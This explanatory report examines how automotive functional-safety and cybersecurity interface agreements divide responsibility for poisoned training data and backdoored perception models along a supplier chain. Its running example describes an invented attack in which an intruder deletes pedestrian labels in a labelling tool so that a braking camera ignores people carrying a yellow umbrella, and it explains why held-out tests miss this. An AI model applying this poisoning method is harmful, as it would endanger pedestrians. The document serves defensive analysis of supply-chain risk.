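# How automotive interface agreements divide responsibility for poisoned training data and models

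## What are the supply chain, the attack and the agreements in question?

An interface agreement is a document that divides the safety or cybersecurity work on a vehicle part between a carmaker and a supplier, or between a supplier and its own supplier. It suits parts that one side can specify in advance and the other can build to that specification.

Perception software fits it less well. It turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (laser scanning) into a list of the people, vehicles and signs around a car, and much of it now relies on machine learning. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) explains that engineers no longer write all of the logic as source code, but train models on large collections of examples, often labelled beforehand. Anyone who can alter the examples can therefore alter the logic, which is the starting point of *AI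 Data Security* (2025), a guide by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and Britain. This is difficult for carmakers because most of the examples come from someone else, several contracts away.

### One braking system and its six handovers

One example is a car that brakes by itself when its camera detects a pedestrian in its path. The carmaker, called the original equipment manufacturer (OEM) in the standards, buys the whole system from a Tier 1 supplier, a company that sells to it directly. The Tier 1 makes the camera unit but buys the perception model, the learned part that finds pedestrians in the picture, from a software company. The software company is a Tier 2 supplier because it sells to a Tier 1.

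The software company, in turn, downloads pretrained weights from an open project. Weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned, in this case from earlier training on general images. To adapt them to road scenes, the company licenses driving footage from a dataset vendor and sends it to an annotation contractor, whose workers draw a box around every pedestrian, cyclist and car and label what is in it. The contractor is short of staff, so it passes part of the job to subcontracted workers. The software company then trains the downloaded model further on the labelled footage, a step known as fine-tuning.

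| Handover | What changes hands | Does a signed contract normally exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 to carmaker | The finished braking system | Yes, a supply contract with interface agreements beside it |
| Software company to Tier 1 | The trained perception model | Yes, a development or licence contract, which should also come with interface agreements |
| Open project to software company | Pretrained weights | No. The company accepts a public licence by using the files |
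| Dataset vendor to software company | Driving footage | Yes, a data licence |
| Software company to annotation contractor, and back | Footage out, labels back | Yes, a services contract, often with a thin specification |
| Subcontracted workers to annotation contractor | Labels | Yes, or a work platform's standard terms, but nothing between the workers and the software company |

The last column describes ordinary commercial practice and is not based on a count of contracts, because contracts of this kind are rarely public. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) assembled a large dataset of the organisations that pass models, data and money to one another, but even that dataset is incomplete because public documents leave out private deals.

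The example is invented, but most of the links in its supply chain have real counterparts. Between December 2021 and April 2022, Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 people at three carmakers, a supplier and an annotation company in the Swedish car industry. One interviewee described an outside firm that drives the roads and collects the data. The researchers also found that outside companies do more and more of the labelling, often without clear written requirements, and that a company receiving labels cannot judge how reliable they are unless it knows how the annotators worked. The broader finding, and the most relevant to interface agreements, is that carmakers could not yet deal with "data" companies through the established purchasing routines they use for component makers.

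That was one country's industry several years ago, and practice has changed somewhat since. For *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 practitioners and researchers in late 2024 and early 2025. They heard that teams keep labelling guidelines under version control and refine them as problems come up. They also heard that defining the requirements was still mostly ad hoc, that labelling pays too badly to attract specialists, and that outsourcing to save money weakens oversight. They class the annotation company in their sample as a Tier 2 supplier, but it is harder to say whether the two standards would treat it as a supplier.

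### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Poisoning is deliberate tampering with training data, labels or a pretrained model so that the finished model misbehaves. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates data poisoning, in which the attacker controls part of the training data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters. Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, which a customer would soon notice. The concern for a carmaker is the backdoor, which is hidden behaviour, planted by poisoning, that appears only when a particular input, called the trigger, is present. In NIST's example, the trigger is a square of white pixels that, when added to any picture, makes the model give the answer the attacker wanted. The trigger has to be rare in normal use, or the model's owners would see it misbehave.

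The best-known demonstration concerns road signs. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes how an earlier team trained a classifier that read ordinary stop signs correctly but mistook a stop sign with a yellow sticker for a speed-limit sign. In this attack, the attacker puts the sticker on a small share of the training images, changes their labels, and lets training run as usual.

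An intruder could attack the braking system by getting into the annotation contractor's labelling tool, where they can change labels but not pictures. The trigger must therefore be something already in the footage, such as a yellow umbrella. The intruder deletes the box around every pedestrian carrying one. Training adjusts the model's weights so that its output matches the labels as closely as possible. Thousands of ordinary frames teach the model to mark pedestrians, while a few altered frames teach it to treat a person under a yellow umbrella as background. A large enough model can learn both, and Cinà and colleagues point out that the attack depends on this spare capacity. The resulting camera system finds pedestrians in general but misses those with yellow umbrellas.

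Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the attack. The software company measures accuracy on frames that it held back from training, and hardly any of them contain a yellow umbrella, so the attack barely changes the score. Detection is even less likely if the same contractor labelled the test frames through the same tool, because the boxes would be missing there too and the test would count each missed pedestrian as a correct answer.

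Cinà and colleagues distinguish three situations in which an attacker gets this chance: the victim trains a model from scratch on outside data, fine-tunes a downloaded model on outside data, or has someone else do the training. The software company is in the second situation. The Tier 1 is in the third, because it receives a finished model and can only test it. An attacker at the software company would only have to keep the model accurate enough to pass the Tier 1's acceptance tests. An attacker could also get in through the open weights. The NSA guide warns that bad training data can compromise both the model trained on it and any model later built on that one.

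Bad labelling is common and usually accidental, whereas poisoning is deliberate. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) sorts recurring labelling errors into 18 types, based on interviews across the car supply chain. They include wrong classes, badly drawn boxes and rare cases that nobody labelled. Annotators disagreed over whether a pedestrian on a scooter should count. Causes included fatigue, vague instructions and too little review.

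In a single frame, a box that a tired worker forgot looks the same as one that an intruder deleted. The two differ in the pattern across frames and in who knows about it. If annotators skip scooter riders, the model will be poor at detecting scooter riders for everyone, and a test with correctly labelled scooter riders will reveal the weakness. Clearer instructions and a second reviewer will reduce it. With a backdoor, an attacker has picked the failing case because tests are unlikely to include it, and can also decide when and where the failure happens by having someone stand at the kerb with the right umbrella. Innocent errors probably also help hide planted ones, because a few more missing boxes attract no attention in a dataset where boxes are often missing. Tight budgets add to this problem. In their study of labelling requirements, Saeeda and colleagues report cases in which teams halved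 their manual review and wrong labels slipped through in the unchecked data.

Few real poisoning attacks are on record. NIST lists Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users corrupted within a day in 2016, large campaigns against Gmail's spam filter, and a poisoning of the malware-checking service VirusTotal. All of them hit systems that kept learning from public input after release, and none involved a vehicle. NIST also considers poisoning difficult in practice, because the attacker needs control over training. That is reassuring for a company that collects and labels its own data and trains its own models. In the running example, however, the open project, the dataset vendor, the annotation contractor and its subcontracted workers each have some of that control before the Tier 1 has seen any model.

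### The two standards and the responsibility matrix

The safety standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), known as ISO 26262, is meant to prevent harm from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Its development interface agreement (DIA) specifies which safety activities the customer and supplier each do and what documents they exchange. The security standard, ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), known as ISO/SAE 21434, sets requirements for managing the risk of attacks on the same systems from concept to scrapping. Its cybersecurity interface agreement (CIA) divides that work between customer and supplier.

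Poisoning falls between safety and security. It can cause a safety failure, such as a car not braking, but the cause is an attack that takes place in a labelling tool long before the vehicle exists. A safety engineer could reasonably classify it as a security problem, and a security engineer as a data-quality problem.

Both agreements usually contain a responsibility matrix, a table that lists activities down the side and marks what each company does for each one. The usual letters are R for responsible (does the work), A for accountable (approves the result), S for supporting, I for informed and C for consulted, hence the name RASIC. The template in VDA's *Automotive Cyber Security* (2021), from the German carmakers' and suppliers' association, leaves out "consulted" and works with the other four. Its rows are mostly work products, meaning the documents or other results that serve as evidence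 that somebody did an activity. For the braking system, two rows in that style might read:

| Work product | Carmaker | Tier 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat analysis and risk assessment | R | S |
| Cybersecurity case | A | R |

The threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) identifies threats to the system and rates their risk. Here the carmaker does this analysis because it knows the vehicle, and the Tier 1 helps by checking it against a generic analysis of its own product. The cybersecurity case is the argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The Tier 1 writes it for its system, and the carmaker approves it.

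The matrix has only two company columns because an agreement has only two parties. For the levels below, the VDA template has each supplier make a further agreement with its own supplier. ISO 26262 likewise applies its customer-supplier rules at every level, including subcontracts, with exceptions for some off-the-shelf parts. To find out who is responsible for protecting the labelling tool, the carmaker would have to follow the matrices down the chain, provided that each one exists and the carmaker is allowed to see it. A matrix also assigns only the work listed in its rows, so if no row covers the integrity of the labels, the two companies can fill in every cell without assigning that work to anyone.

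### Preventing, detecting and answering for

"Responsibility for poisoning" can mean three different duties. Preventing poisoning means stopping the tampering or keeping tampered material out, for example by vetting workers, restricting who can edit labels, and checking that the files received match the files sent. Detecting it means finding it once it is in the data, the trained model or the behaviour of cars on the road. Answering for it means repairing the model and the cars, notifying customers and authorities, and paying for the harm.

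In the umbrella case these duties fall on three companies. The annotation contractor is best placed to prevent the attack, because it decides who can log in to the labelling tool. The software company has the best chance of detecting it, because it holds the footage, the labels and the weights and can compare them, whereas the Tier 1 may have only the finished model. The carmaker has to answer for it first, because it sold the car, will have to organise the repair, and is probably the first company an injured pedestrian will turn to. Three contracts link the carmaker to the contractor, and the carmaker has signed only one.

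If the backdoor had come in with the pretrained weights, the open project would have had to prevent it, and the software company has no signed contract that would let it demand anything from that project. The carmaker would be no better off. One of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees, thinking of possible litigation, said it was "not good enough to just believe what our supplier says" and that the company would have to find out what data went into the system.

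Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, make a similar division for AI supply chains in general. They separate preventing a harm from halting it (recourse), correcting it (repair) and compensating for it (reparation). Answering for poisoning covers their repair and reparation, and adds notification. Their scheme, which starts from harms that have already come to light, has no separate category for detection, but backdoors require one. If a car fails to brake for a pedestrian with a yellow umbrella, the failure will look at first like an ordinary misjudgement by the camera system. Until somebody finds the altered labels, no company will know that there is anything to repair in the other cars.

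## What does ISO 26262 make a customer and supplier agree?

Clause 5 of Part 8 of ISO 26262 sets out the rules for development interface agreements in about five pages. It requires the customer and the supplier to comply with the clause jointly and to agree their responsibilities for the whole life of a part, from concept to decommissioning. It does not specify which of them does what. Automotive SPIN (2021), an Italian network of car-software practitioners, notes that a customer could hand the hazard analysis to its supplier, and does not regard this as a flaw, because safety emerges from the whole system. Frese, Hatebur and colleagues from Ford and the University of Duisburg-Essen explain in *Integration of Development Interface Agreement, Supplier Safety Assessment and Safety Management* that the standard prescribes no method for splitting the technical responsibilities because it has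 to work for very different projects.

In the running example, two of these agreements should exist, one between the carmaker and the Tier 1 and one between the Tier 1 and the software company. The second matters more for the yellow-umbrella backdoor because it binds the company that trains the model.

### From choosing a supplier to building the car

The clause follows the order of a purchase. Before signing, the customer evaluates whether the supplier can develop parts of comparable complexity and automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), a grade from A to D for how much risk reduction a function needs. ISO suggests evidence such as a quality management system, past performance and the results of earlier safety assessments. According to a summary by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, the 2011 edition also required the request for quotation to contain a formal request to comply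 with ISO 26262, a definition of the part, and the safety goals or requirements with their ASIL. A software company with an excellent record in conventional code could satisfy all of this without controlling who edits its training labels. The Tier 1 may add a question about labelling to its criteria on its own initiative.

Planning comes next and produces the DIA. Both companies then carry out the plan, and the result is assessed. Frese and colleagues describe an assessment procedure based on the 2011 edition. The carmaker appoints a team, the supplier gives the team access to the relevant information and tools, and the team recommends accepting, conditionally accepting or rejecting the level of safety achieved. Frese and colleagues advise the team to concentrate on the product's engineering documents rather than process descriptions or presentations, and to check detailed requirements by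 sampling. A team that worked this way at the software company might well ask for the labelling instructions, but it would have little reason to check the labels themselves.

The last stage in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* is an agreement for production, operation, service and decommissioning. The umbrella backdoor would most likely surface in this period, after a car on the road encountered the trigger. Investigators would then want the original footage and labels, but if the software company had deleted them when the project closed, nobody could check them for the missing boxes. The production agreement is an obvious place for a duty to keep these records, but the required contents of the DIA do not include one.

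### The eleven required contents

Applied FuSa's *Development Interface Agreement* (2025), an episode of a podcast for functional safety engineers, quotes and explains all eleven things that a DIA must contain. The standard letters them a to k. Sorted by subject, they are:

| Items | What the customer and supplier must settle |
|---|---|
| a, b | Who their safety managers are, and which safety activities they will jointly drop or adapt |
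| c, e | Which activities each of them performs, and what kind of responsibility each has for every activity |
| d, g | Which information and work products they share and review, and which processes, methods and tools they use to work together |
| f | The target values for hardware faults |
| h | Which of them performs the safety validation |
| i, j, k | How the supplier's work will be assessed, when the assessment report is due, and the customer's right to send an auditor |

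Naming the safety managers (a) gives the Tier 1 someone to call if it suspects the labels have been tampered with. But that person handles safety, and the annotation contractor's IT security team, which has no role in this agreement, would probably be the first to notice an intruder.

The customer and supplier can jointly drop or adapt activities (b), which is known as tailoring. A supplier that delivers only software can leave out the hardware requirements, for example, and according to Applied FuSa almost any change is acceptable if the parties can justify that safety does not suffer. Suppose the software company proposes to skip line-by-line review for the perception model, because nobody can review millions of weights as if they were code. Since the tailoring is joint, the Tier 1 can ask what will replace the review, although item b does not require it to ask. A check of the training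 data would be a sensible answer.

Items c and e come closest to assigning responsibility for poisoning. If the companies list "control of access to the labelling tool" as an activity, they must record who is responsible for it. The RASIC letters appear only as an example in a note, so the companies can use other categories.

Items d and g, which cover sharing, would determine whether the Tier 1 sees anything besides the finished model. Item d could entitle the Tier 1 to the labels, their edit history, or a summary of either. Item g could specify how the companies transfer files and how the recipient checks that they arrived unchanged. That check would detect changes made to the model on its way to the Tier 1, but it would miss changes the intruder made in the labelling tool, because the altered labels would arrive exactly as they were sent.

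Item f covers the single-point fault metric and the latent fault metric, which measure how well a circuit design copes with random hardware faults. It has no bearing on the backdoor, because a deleted box is not a random hardware fault. It is the only item that requires the parties to write down numbers. No item requires a comparable number for data, such as a minimum share of labels that a second person must review.

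Safety validation (h) is the final check that the safety concepts reduce the risk enough for every safety goal. The carmaker builds the vehicle, so it normally has full responsibility for this check, and a sensor supplier helps. This division of work determines who runs the last tests before sale, but not whether any of those tests includes the trigger.

The remaining items give the Tier 1 its best chance to inspect the software company. Under item k, an auditor appointed by the Tier 1 can visit the premises and ask how labels come in and who can change them. But a functional safety audit examines whether a company follows its safety processes, so the auditor will look at label security only if one of those processes covers it. The right to audit also doesn't extend to the annotation contractor, where the labelling tool is. Items i and j are weaker still, because a note to the standard allows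 the supplier to carry out the safety assessment of its own work, internally or through a service provider.

A DIA normally has two parties, but Applied FuSa argues that one agreement can usefully cover a customer and several suppliers, including how the suppliers divide work among themselves. A single DIA signed by the Tier 1, the software company and the annotation contractor would cover both the labelling tool and the acceptance tests. The Tier 1 would also learn who the contractor is, which the software company may prefer not to disclose.

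### When the supplier does not know the customer

All of this assumes two companies negotiating about a particular vehicle. Much software instead reaches carmakers as what ISO 26262 calls a safety element out of context (SEooC), which a supplier develops for many customers without a specific vehicle in view. The supplier does not know the final system's safety goals, so it writes down assumptions about how customers will use the component and passes these on in a safety manual. According to the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German industry association, the manual sets out the constraints and activities that the integrator must observe. The integrator then has to confirm that the assumptions hold in its own vehicle.

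The 2011 edition of ISO 26262 exempted only off-the-shelf hardware parts from its rules on customers and suppliers. The 2018 edition also exempts an off-the-shelf software component, provided that it wasn't built to order for specific safety requirements and that the supplier either developed it out of context or had it qualified under a separate clause. If the software company in the running example sold its perception model from a catalogue, the Tier 1 might not need a DIA with that company.

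Chip designers sign DIAs for such components anyway. In *Distributed Development Of IP And SoC In Compliance With Automotive ISO 26262*, a white paper in Semiconductor Engineering, the company that assembles a chip signs a separate DIA with the supplier of each design block. Kurt Schuler of Arteris IP, which licenses such blocks, describes the DIA as an agreement on the assumptions of use in *Managing functional safety in complex automotive supply chains*, published in Embedded Computing Design.

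Assumptions of use are a poor way to convey information about poisoning, because they describe how the customer will use the model. The software company might assume that the camera sits at a certain height, that the windscreen is clean, and that radar confirms each detection before the car brakes. The Tier 1 can check each of these in the vehicle, but the umbrella backdoor will still be there when all of them hold. The Tier 1 also needs to know where the supplier's footage came from, who labelled it, and who could change the labels afterwards. A safety manual could include that information, but it would be a disclosure about how the supplier made the model rather than an assumption of use.

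The assumption about radar could still reduce the harm from a camera that misses people with yellow umbrellas if the car brakes when either sensor finds a pedestrian, but not if it requires both to agree. The parties would discuss this choice for ordinary safety reasons, so it is one of the few places where routine safety engineering can limit a backdoor even if nobody has considered backdoors.

The open project's pretrained weights fit the standard even less well. A project description on the website of BSI, the British standards body, reviews the routes for using software that a company did not develop for the purpose. It describes the out-of-context route as unsuitable for existing software that was not originally developed that way, qualification as practical only for small and simple components, and arguing from a record of safe use as difficult because feedback from the field is usually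 limited. A general image model is large, already exists, and came from people who probably never considered a braking system. Its record of use elsewhere would also be weak evidence about a backdoor, because a backdoor whose trigger had never appeared would not show up in that record.

### Agreements that are only tables

Applied FuSa reports that the DIA is surprisingly often only a table of all the work products in ISO 26262, with columns for who writes each one and whether the other side receives it. By its count, such a table, with a cover page naming the safety managers, meets six of the clause's eleven requirements. It falls short on activities (c), information other than work products (d), responsibility for each activity (e) and hardware target values (f), and it omits the shared processes, methods and tools (g).

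That is one practitioner's experience, but Frese and colleagues offer some support from inside a carmaker. They say a DIA has to define who is responsible for each document, when and how fully the companies exchange it, and how closely the other side reviews it. Their improved version adds delivery dates, maturity levels and a list of the documents that stay with the supplier. They use "document" broadly, to include models and source code, and link each one to an activity in the standard, but the agreement is still organized by document. The standard does not require this form. It includes a sample DIA in an annex, which companies are free to ignore. According to Fraunhofer, the sample in the 2011 edition was arranged by activity and by the data exchanged.

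For conventional software, the shortcut does limited damage. If the agreement makes the supplier deliver a software design and a test report, the customer can infer most of what the supplier did to produce them. The work products for a trained model reveal less about how it was made. To get from the raw footage to the finished weights, somebody chose the frames, sent them to the contractor, received and merged the labels, corrected some and started the training. The 2018 edition has no work product for a labelled training set, a gap addressed by ISO/PAS 8800, a separate specification on AI safety. A table copied from the 2018 list will therefore have a row for the test report but none for any of these steps, including the one during which the intruder acts.

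The table omits the items that would have helped. A full item c would require the companies to describe how the supplier develops the model. Applied FuSa recommends doing this by referring to a fixed version of each company's written development process. That would bring the software company's labelling safeguards into the DIA without a separate clause, provided its process covers labelling. A process written for hand-written code would add nothing about labels, but the DIA would still look complete.

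LHP Engineering Solutions, a consultancy with an interest in selling help with such agreements, also complains that when a supplier's DIA does not mention configuration baselines (fixed, identified versions of the files), everything that depends on the DIA becomes vague too. This applies to data, whoever makes it. Without a baseline, the software company cannot show which version of the labels trained the model in the car, and it has no earlier version to compare them with.

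### Whether "activities" and "information" include poisoning controls

A carefully written DIA could cover poisoning without any change to the standard. Applied FuSa reads "activities of the safety lifecycle" as all the tasks needed to develop the required work products, including tasks the standard never mentions. The software company cannot train the model without labels, so labelling would be one of these activities, and item e would require the parties to name who is responsible for it. Applied FuSa reads "information" just as broadly, as any type of information the parties exchange, which could include the history of label edits or the names of the contractor's subcontractors. On this reading, a DIA that omits labelling is incomplete, and the Tier 1 has grounds to reject it.

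A wide reading of "activities" brings labelling into the agreement, but not the protection of labels. The software company can list itself as responsible for labelling and add nothing more. It can produce a model without vetting the people who can edit labels or comparing the labels with an earlier copy, so the wide reading doesn't cover those tasks. They would be listed only if someone analysing how the car might miss a pedestrian thought of an intruder deleting boxes. None of the eleven contents mentions data, labels or tampering, and an explanatory note would not close the gap, because ISO states that notes and examples are guidance, not requirements. An assessor could therefore find that the umbrella project fulfils every item from a to k even if the agreement makes nobody responsible for protecting the labels.

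The wide reading is therefore most useful to a customer that already worries about poisoning, because it gives that customer a place to put its demands and a reason to include them in a safety agreement. It does not alert a customer that has never considered poisoning to the risk.

A supplier that wanted to refuse the demands could cite the standard's scope. ISO confines Part 8 to hazards from "malfunctioning behaviour" and excludes nominal performance, roughly how well a system does its job when nothing in it is faulty. The supplier might argue that a camera which overlooks some pedestrians is performing poorly but has no fault. That argument is weak once somebody has found the deleted boxes, but the parties negotiate the DIA long before then. The standard covers random hardware failures and systematic failures, which have a definite cause in how people designed or made the product. A backdoor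 resembles a systematic failure because every car with the same model has it, but the scope statement neither includes nor excludes deliberate causes. Whether a deliberately inserted fault counts as a systematic fault under ISO 26262 is in dispute. If it does, the parties have to divide the work of avoiding it in the DIA, like other safety work; otherwise, they can leave it to the cybersecurity interface agreement (CIA).

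### The third edition

ISO is revising the whole series. ISO (2026) opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft of the new Part 8 on 14 October 2026, so voting should close in early January 2027. BSI's committee page, *Safety and security of electrical and electronic components in road vehicles*, shows public comment on Parts 7, 8 and 9 opening in Britain on the same day. The draft is about a year ahead of the timetable in *Automotive Standards Update*, published in July 2026 by the training company Omnex, which put this ballot in the last quarter of 2027 and publication in the second quarter of 2028. *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262*, an older forecast from the consultancy Kugler Maag, put publication in 2027. That now looks like the better guess, although a large number of comments could still delay it.

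Kugler Maag also expected the new edition to include guidelines for handling training data, and Omnex lists validation of training data among the gaps the committees need to close. But the scope statement of the draft Part 8 mentions neither machine learning nor data. It lists the same supporting processes as in 2018, still starting with "interfaces within distributed developments". Guidance could still appear in another part of the series or within clause 5 itself.

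Even a much better clause 5 would take years to affect the cars being sold. The draft, like the 2018 edition, exempts systems already under development when it is published. A carmaker that began work on its braking system in 2026 could therefore finish it and sell it for years under agreements written to the 2018 list.

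## What does ISO/SAE 21434 make a customer and supplier agree?

If the parties leave deliberate tampering out of their safety agreement, the cybersecurity interface agreement (CIA) should cover it. Clause 7 of ISO/SAE 21434 sets the rules for the CIA but, like the safety standard, lets the companies decide how to divide responsibility. Stephenson (2023) explains in *How to Maximize Your Investment in Cybersecurity* that the clause covers all the phases to which the agreement applies, and that a company can manage its internal suppliers much as it manages outside ones. A carmaker with its own labelling team could therefore have a CIA with that team.

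### Choosing the supplier and asking for a price

The customer starts by checking whether the supplier can do the security work. The supplier provides a record of capability with evidence of how it manages security, according to *Supply Chain Strategies*, a video from the vehicle-security company Upstream. VDA QMC's *Automotive SPICE® for Cybersecurity Process Reference and Assessment Model* (2025), which assessors use to judge development processes, gives a longer list. The customer may look at the supplier's methods for analysing threats, its performance in earlier projects, and proof of an information security management system (company-wide rules for protecting its own data and computers).

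Those rules should cover who can log in to the software company's servers, where it keeps the footage and the merged labels. This makes the security check more useful against poisoning than its counterpart in the safety standard, but the rules do not apply to the contractor's labelling tool.

A customer may also knowingly choose a supplier with weak security. Wilson (2022), an engineer at the self-driving company Motional, points out in *Yours, Mine, and Ours* that buyers pick a supplier mainly for what its part does. If the supplier lacks security expertise, the buyer can offer guidance, recommend a third party to work with it, or pay for the missing activities. An annotation company that draws accurate boxes but has never employed a product-security engineer would be a likely candidate for such help.

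The request for quotation comes next. AVCDL's *Supply Chain Material*, part of a security development framework that Motional uses, puts the capability questions in an earlier request for information and the CIA at the quotation stage. VDA QMC expects the request for quotation to include a plan for correcting any shortcomings the customer found.

Suppliers have to price the security work, so they need to know early which activities are theirs. Sii Poland's *The Cybersecurity Interface Agreement (CIA) and why you need one* (2026), a guide by an engineering services company, warns that suppliers who discover requirements late run into cost overruns and delays. This applies to poisoning controls too. If the software company has to pay a second team to relabel some of the frames and compare the results, it will want to include that cost in its quotation rather than absorb it a year later.

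Sii Poland advises companies to have the CIA in place before the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). That order is awkward for poisoning, because companies are most likely to learn that the labels need protection during the TARA, after they have agreed on the work and the price. Sii Poland also recommends reviewing the CIA whenever the architecture or a supplier changes. A new threat found in the TARA would be an equally good reason for a review, but the parties would have to add that condition to the agreement.

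### What the CIA contains

Wilson lists seven required elements: contacts, activities and who is responsible for each, tailoring, work products, information sharing, milestones, and the period the agreement covers. The standard's sample template is in an informative annex, so companies can use any layout. How much these elements help against the umbrella attack depends on the details.

The contacts should include incident responders as well as project engineers, since Sii Poland notes that these are often different people. But as with the safety managers in the DIA, none of the contacts in the Tier 1's agreement would be at the annotation contractor.

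Coding guidelines are an obvious requirement to tailor, since nobody writes a model's weights by hand. The Tier 1 could agree to drop them for the model if the software company adopts rules for editing training labels.

Sii Poland suggests four levels of confidentiality for information sharing. At the strictest level, only the company that created a document may see it. At the second, both the customer and the supplier may see it. The two looser levels allow others to see it too. If the software company marks its label audit at the second level, the Tier 1 can read the audit but can't show it to the carmaker.

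Milestones determine how much work the companies have to redo when they find poisoned data. If the software company checks the labels before training, it only has to redraw a deleted box. After training, it also has to train the model again, and once the carmaker has approved the system, the Tier 1 and the carmaker have to repeat their tests too.

A CIA has to stay valid for a long time. Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434*, argue that a CIA, unlike a functional safety agreement, must cover a relationship that continues beyond development. The contrast is smaller than they suggest, because ISO 26262 also has the companies agree on production, operation and service, but security work does continue for longer because attackers keep finding new methods. The chipmaker NXP points out that vehicles and their parts can remain in use for more than 20 years,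 while the standard allows a company to end security support sooner. If the annotation contractor's agreement ends with the labelling project, the contractor has no duty under it to keep the edit history or to report an old break-in it discovers later.

### The VDA template, row by row

The VDA template has a row for each of the standard's work products, but training data, labels and weights are not named in any of them. The table below lists the rows that could still include a duty concerning poisoning, with a suggestion for each in the last column.

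| Work product | Who does the work | What the other company receives | Possible poisoning duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat analysis, including assets and attack paths | Carmaker, with a check by the Tier 1 | Summary, with the full version on site | List labels and weights as assets |
| Cybersecurity specifications | Tier 1 | Full document | Require an edit history for labels |
| Evidence of tool management | Tier 1 | Summary, with the full version on site | Include the labelling tool |
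| Integration and verification reports | Tier 1 | Summary, with the full version on site | Report tests for backdoors |
| Monitoring sources, triggers and events | Both | Not specified | Watch for break-ins at data companies |
| Weaknesses and vulnerability analysis | Both | Summary | Report unexplained label changes |
| Incident response plan | Tier 1 | Summary, with the full version on site | Cover a poisoned model in cars already sold |

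The threat analysis matters most, because the specifications and tests that follow deal only with threats that somebody has already identified. The standard's definitions fit the umbrella attack closely, so an analyst who thought of the attack could easily record it. The weights are an asset, and their integrity is a property worth protecting. The damage scenario is a car hitting a pedestrian, whom the standard explicitly counts as a road user. The attack path is the set of deliberate actions that leads to the collision, from the intruder's login at the contractor to the person standing at the kerb with a yellow umbrella.

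It is less clear that anyone would think of poisoned training data. In the template, the carmaker performs the TARA and the Tier 1 only checks it. Sii Poland adds that Tier 2 suppliers typically do not need to perform a TARA and should concentrate on implementing controls. So the software company that knows how labels get into the training run does no threat analysis, and the carmaker may never have heard of the labelling tool.

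Other companies divide the work differently. Grimm and colleagues drew on their own industry projects and on discussions with practitioners at at least seven automotive companies. They found that it is often unclear whether the supplier, the customer or both should perform the TARA. The risk of poisoning is a good reason for both to perform it.

A supplier could also object that the labelling tool is out of scope. ISO/SAE limits the standard to electrical and electronic systems in production vehicles. Companies may consider outside systems such as back-end servers, but those systems remain out of scope. The Tier 1 can demand protection for the finished weights because they are in the car. The Tier 1 would have to show that the weights can be trusted only if the labels can, in order to extend that protection to the tool. Some companies already write agreements that cover tools. Exponent (2025),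 an engineering consultancy, describes CIAs in the AVCDL framework as covering toolchains as well as companies, with measurable obligations.

#### Monitoring and triage

Once the companies are monitoring for vulnerabilities, the template gives both the same jobs. Each selects its own sources of security information, such as public vulnerability databases, and triages what comes in. ISO/SAE defines triage as deciding whether a piece of information is relevant to the component. The standard calls the criteria for this decision "triggers", which are unrelated to backdoor triggers. Relevant information becomes a cybersecurity event, which the companies examine for weaknesses.

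Suppose the maker of the labelling tool announces that, for one month, outsiders could have edited its customers' labels. If the Tier 1's criteria list only the camera's processor, operating system and network software, the Tier 1 discards the announcement because it matches none of them. A note in the VDA template has the companies tell each other, or agree on, how much information is enough to raise an event. They could use that discussion to add the labelling tool and the sources of training data to the criteria.

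Even then, the announcement might not get urgent attention. Grimm and colleagues criticise the standard because its triage only filters information, whereas IT security teams use triage to deal with the worst cases first. They also question its definition of a cybersecurity incident as a situation "in the field". They argue that if this means during operation, it excludes incidents during development. The Tier 1 could then have a complete incident response plan that doesn't cover a break-in at the contractor while the model is still being trained.

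#### Summaries and site visits

Most rows in the template have the exchange level "short as deliverable and full at location", which means the customer receives a summary and can read the complete document on the supplier's premises. The Tier 1 delivers the cybersecurity specifications in full, although VDA concedes that technical restrictions could make this difficult. For weaknesses and vulnerability analyses from monitoring, the template provides only for a summary.

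A summary is enough to confirm that a penetration test took place and what it found, but it is a poor way to check labels, because a reviewer could honestly report no findings without ever comparing the boxes with the pictures. A site visit would be better, but the carmaker's agreement gives it access only to the Tier 1's documents, and the software company holds the footage and labels.

### How a duty can disappear over three agreements

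Sii Poland strongly advises against putting several suppliers into one cybersecurity interface agreement (CIA). It says a carmaker, a Tier 1 supplier and two Tier 2 suppliers should have three separate agreements, because a CIA is a contract, and a two-party document leaves less room for ambiguity and conflict. Applied FuSa gave the opposite advice for safety agreements. Separate agreements are easier to negotiate and keep each company's secrets from the others, but they allow a requirement to change at every level of the supply chain.

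Suppose the carmaker's threat analysis does identify label tampering, and the carmaker puts a clear requirement into its CIA with the Tier 1. Suppose also that the software company signs a CIA with the annotation contractor, which it may not think it needs. The requirement could change as follows:

| Agreement | Requirement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Carmaker and Tier 1 | Protect the pedestrian model's training data against tampering | Nothing |
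| Tier 1 and software company | Deliver the model with a digital signature and no known vulnerabilities | The training data |
| Software company and annotation contractor | Keep the footage confidential | The integrity of the labels |

Each company has acted reasonably. The Tier 1 receives a finished model, so it has turned the carmaker's requirement into one it can check on delivery. It has probably not explained the attack behind the requirement, because threat analyses are sensitive and, as Grimm and colleagues report, customers and suppliers typically share the bare minimum. VDA QMC suggests that companies might also pass on the security goals for context, but only in a note. The software company sees a requirement about a file, so it signs the file. Its own worry about the contractor is that footage showing faces and number plates might leak, and their agreement covers that.

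All three matrices could be complete. The carmaker's matrix lists the Tier 1 as responsible for protecting the training data, and the Tier 1 can produce a valid signature as evidence, even though the intruder deleted the boxes before the software company signed anything.

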